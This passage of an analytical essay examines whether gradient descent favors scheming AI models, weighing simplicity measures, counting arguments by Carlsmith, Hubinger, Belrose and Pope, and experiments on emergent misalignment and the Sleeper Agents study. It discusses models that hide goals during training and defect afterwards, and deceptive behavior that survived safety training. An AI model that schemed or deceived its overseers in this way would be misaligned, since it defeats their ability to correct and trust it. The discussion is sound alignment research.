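The obvious way to measure it is to count the nonzero weights. Permutation doesn't change this count, and neither does ReLU rescaling, since a positive factor never turns a nonzero weight into zero. But the invertible matrices of attention do change it. Suppose a head's query and key weights are both the 2×2 identity matrix, with four nonzero entries in total. The matrix A = [2 1; 1 1] turns them into

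W_Q·A = [2 1; 1 1] and W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ = [1 −1; −1 2]

Now all eight entries are nonzero, but the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ is still the identity, so every attention score is the same.

Ordinary training also rarely produces exact zeros, so almost every trained network would have nearly the same count. Counting only weights above a threshold would distinguish networks, but the count would no longer be invariant under rescaling. With a threshold of 0.5, the setting (1, 1) has two weights above the threshold and (10, 0.1) has one.

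One could instead take the smallest count among all parameter settings that compute the function. This minimum is invariant, but there is no practical way to find it for a large network, and gradient descent has no known tendency to minimize it. The learning coefficient is a more promising substitute. Smooth symmetries preserve it. In a regular model it equals half the number of parameters, so twice the coefficient can serve as an effective parameter count.

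### How large the advantage could be

Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a schemer could save in a model with a trillion of them. If at most 1% of the parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters at most. But a schemer needs these concepts too, because it must understand what its trainers want. It can save parameters only on the step that turns a concept into a goal, which Hubinger pictures as a pointer into the model's knowledge. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient pointer takes 50 bits or fewer on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer saves about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

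Whether a difference of 50 parameters matters depends on why training favors simplicity. If simplicity helps by freeing weights for other uses, what matters is the fraction of the model's parameters saved, which is negligible here. If training samples networks in proportion to their probability, the absolute number matters, and a 50-bit saving makes a network 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely.

A tiny difference in width would offset even that factor. In a network with a million curved directions, a low-loss region that is 0.0035% wider in each direction gains as much volume. Existing volume estimates are far too imprecise to detect this. A schemer also has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which Carlsmith notes could take additional parameters. The estimate of 50 omits those parameters because it uses Hubinger's assumption that models differ only in their goals.

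If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions.

### How the measures fare

The table applies the first two premises to the measures.

| Measure | Is it well defined for a function? | Does training favor simpler values? |
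|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | no, attention symmetries change it | no known tendency |
| Raw flatness | no, rescaling changes it | in part, since large steps rule out sharp minima |
| Raw norm | no, rescaling changes it | yes, with weight decay |
| Corrected flatness | mostly, given a metric or other reference | no general result |
| Smallest norm on an orbit | mostly, given an architecture | yes, with weight decay |
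| Function probability | yes, given a prior and a set of inputs | roughly, in some small experiments |
| Local volume under the initialization distribution | no, rescaled copies differ | mixed evidence |
| Learning coefficient | mostly, given a data distribution | proved for Bayesian learning but not for SGD |

The smallest norm comes closest to meeting both premises, since weight decay pushes it down. But in the cases researchers have worked out, it measures how sharply the output bends as the input changes, and a goal that takes few words to state may still produce a function that bends sharply.

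Function probability has a clearer link to description length. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that this probability falls roughly exponentially as functions become more complex, though the effect weakens under initializations that make random networks chaotic. The evidence that SGD samples functions according to this probability relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width.

### What the training data leave open

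A schemer and a non-schemer can behave identically throughout training, so a low-loss region defined on the training data can contain both. A second neuron in the running example shows how:

f(x) = b·ReLU(a·x) + d·ReLU(−c·x)

If a and c are positive, the new neuron is inactive at the training input, 1. With a = b = c = 1, the network's output at the input −1 is 0 if d = 0 and 100 if d = 100. But both versions have zero training loss, the same Hessian and the same learning coefficient, and the training loss is zero all along the straight line between them.

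*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two directions in weight space, one toward a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the other toward a model fine-tuned on secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the landscape was similarly wide in both directions, so width on a capability test doesn't distinguish the aligned model from the misaligned one.

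Measuring behavior on more inputs helps only if those inputs reveal the difference. If the measure includes the output at −1, the added curvature is 1 for d = 0 and 10,001 for d = 100. But someone had to know to add −1. For a schemer, the corresponding inputs are the situations in which it would defect, and anyone who could list those could test the model directly.

Scherlis and Belrose also measured local volume on training images that their poisoned network and the ordinary one handled equally well, and the estimates still revealed the poisoned one. They hope volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming. But a small volume does not necessarily indicate hidden bad behavior, because learning more correct labels also shrinks the volume.

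A measure that depends only on the function also cannot distinguish a schemer from a non-schemer that would act the same way in every possible situation. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, would not consider this a limitation, because they hold that a change of goals that never changes behavior has no practical consequences.

### The dispute over counting arguments

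Belrose and Pope mainly criticize the counting argument, which doesn't require scoring individual networks for simplicity. In Carlsmith's version, a schemer could have any of a very wide range of goals and still perform well in training, while a non-schemer would need a fairly specific goal. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

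Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. There are 100 million problems that add two four-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, a network learned from 992 of these problems. The training data doesn't constrain the answers to the rest, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit it. A function chosen uniformly at random from these would solve about 0.005% of new problems. Real networks do generalize to new problems, so training does not choose uniformly from the functions that fit.

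They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. Those probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, much as volume depends on the choice of coordinates.

Hubinger agrees in the comments that counting functions is invalid, but says the arguments he accepts rely on counting parameterizations. One critic objects that symmetries give every kind of model uncountably many parameterizations, so one kind can have "more" than another only under some measure. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count effectively.

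To show how a valid count could work, he uses computer programs, where each additional bit halves a program's probability. Suppose the aligned goal takes 20 bits, having some long-term goal takes 10, and choosing a particular one takes 15 more. Each schemer then takes 25 bits and is 32 times less likely than the aligned program. But there are 2¹⁵ schemers, so together they are 1,024 times as likely as it is.

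In this example no schemer is simpler than the aligned program, yet schemers are far more likely as a group. A counting argument therefore needs the total probability of all schemers. For neural networks, this means adding up the volume of weight space that all schemers occupy, so comparing the local volumes of two networks is not enough.

The outcome is sensitive to the assumptions. Another commenter points out that Hubinger counts only one goal for non-schemers, although many imperfect goals might also lead to good performance without scheming. With 2¹¹ such goals of 20 bits each, non-schemers would be twice as likely as schemers. Belrose has a more fundamental objection, that nothing connects this distribution over programs to gradient descent. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a sound version of the argument would be based on compression or singular learning theory, but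 that nobody yet understands neural networks well enough to formalize it.

In his reply, Carlsmith defends a looser version of the counting argument. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we still know little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting counts against schemers only if they share whatever property training avoids. A schemer, however, pursues the same goal during and after training. Carlsmith adds that good evidence about what SGD favors would quickly outweigh any argument from counting.

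The looser version gives a reason not to dismiss scheming when no better evidence is available, but it doesn't provide a probability because there is no agreed way to count goals.

### Arguments that training disfavors schemers

Arguments for the opposite conclusion face the same limits. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because neural networks, they argue, tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle cues. But how sharply a function changes depends on how one measures distance between inputs. Two prompts that differ only by the word "not" are close on many measures, yet any good model has to answer them differently.

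They also argue that deep networks work like ensembles of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. This counts against schemers in particular only if scheming needs longer chains than the other tasks a capable model performs. To show that it does, someone would have to compare scheming with those tasks under a stated measure, just as someone would have to measure the 50-parameter advantage.

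Claims on either side become testable once they specify a prior, an optimizer and a set of inputs. For example, one could claim that, under a given architecture's standard initialization, the weights that fit a training set but make the network defect in certain test situations have a larger total probability than the weights that fit it and do not. This claim concerns only volume, and a prediction about training must also account for the optimizer. Repeated training runs can test that prediction if the test situations reveal the difference in behavior.

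### Measurements on models that generalize differently

No published study appears to compare these measures between schemers and non-schemers that perform equally well in training. The closest experiments involve simpler differences in behavior.

*Patterning* studies small transformers that judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires correct nesting. Only strings left out of training, such as "))((", reveal which rule a network has learned.

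The researchers looked for training examples that affect one rule's estimated learning coefficient more than the other's. They then trained 100 networks on each of three datasets. Accuracy on the left-out strings is near 1 for the nesting rule and near 0 for the counting rule.

| Training data | Average accuracy on left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more examples expected to penalize the nesting rule | 0.004 |
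| With more examples expected to penalize the counting rule | 0.497 |

The outcomes moved in the predicted direction, even though both rules give the same answer on every added example. The learning coefficient estimates changed only partly as expected, because the examples meant to raise the counting rule's coefficient lowered the estimates for both rules, and lowered the nesting rule's more. The estimates also used a pull toward the trained weights, which more than halves the contribution of any direction with curvature below 5 if the loss is roughly quadratic. Because the researchers changed the data, the experiment can't isolate the learning coefficient as the cause.

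Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, come closer to studying goals. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner more often than chance. In the run they highlight, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each transition, while regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell.

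They prove that the Bayesian trade-off between fit and learning coefficient carries over to rewards, so a Bayesian learner can prefer a simpler policy with higher regret until it has seen enough episodes. How this relates to SGD is an open problem. The corner policy also earns less reward than the cheese policy, so the comparison is between policies that do not train equally well. Late in training, the estimated learning coefficient kept falling while the policy hardly changed, so it also reflects how the weights implement the policy.

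The closest measurement for language models is in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. To confine the misalignment to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects.

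They compared the general and narrow versions for three kinds of fine-tuning. One adds a single vector to the model's internal activity, and the other two are LoRA adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to existing weights. In all three, the general version reached a lower training loss more efficiently, usually with a smaller norm. Its loss also rose less when they added noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow versions became generally misaligned.

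The norm of a LoRA adapter's matrices can change without affecting the model's output, because only the product of the matrices matters, as with query and key weights. The single vector's norm can't change this way, so its result is easier to interpret. But the general version, which changed the weights less, also fit the training data better, so training could favor it without any preference for small norms. Its answers also differed more from the original model's, with about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

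The conference version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, notes that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that such narrow training causes broad misalignment. This is a reason to distrust any intuition about what training favors.

Follow-up work is mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong run with better overall alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the data. Models' apparent recovery after a few aligned examples was largely due to differences in response length.

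All of these models misbehave openly on the training task, so none of them is a schemer. Hubinger points to a closer case, the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which he and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave deceptively. In the larger models, deceptive reasoning survived safety training. A critic replies that deception that arises on its own, in service of another goal, might be easier or harder to remove than deception that was trained in deliberately. Both are discussing whether deception persists once it is present, and neither compares flatness, norm or volume.
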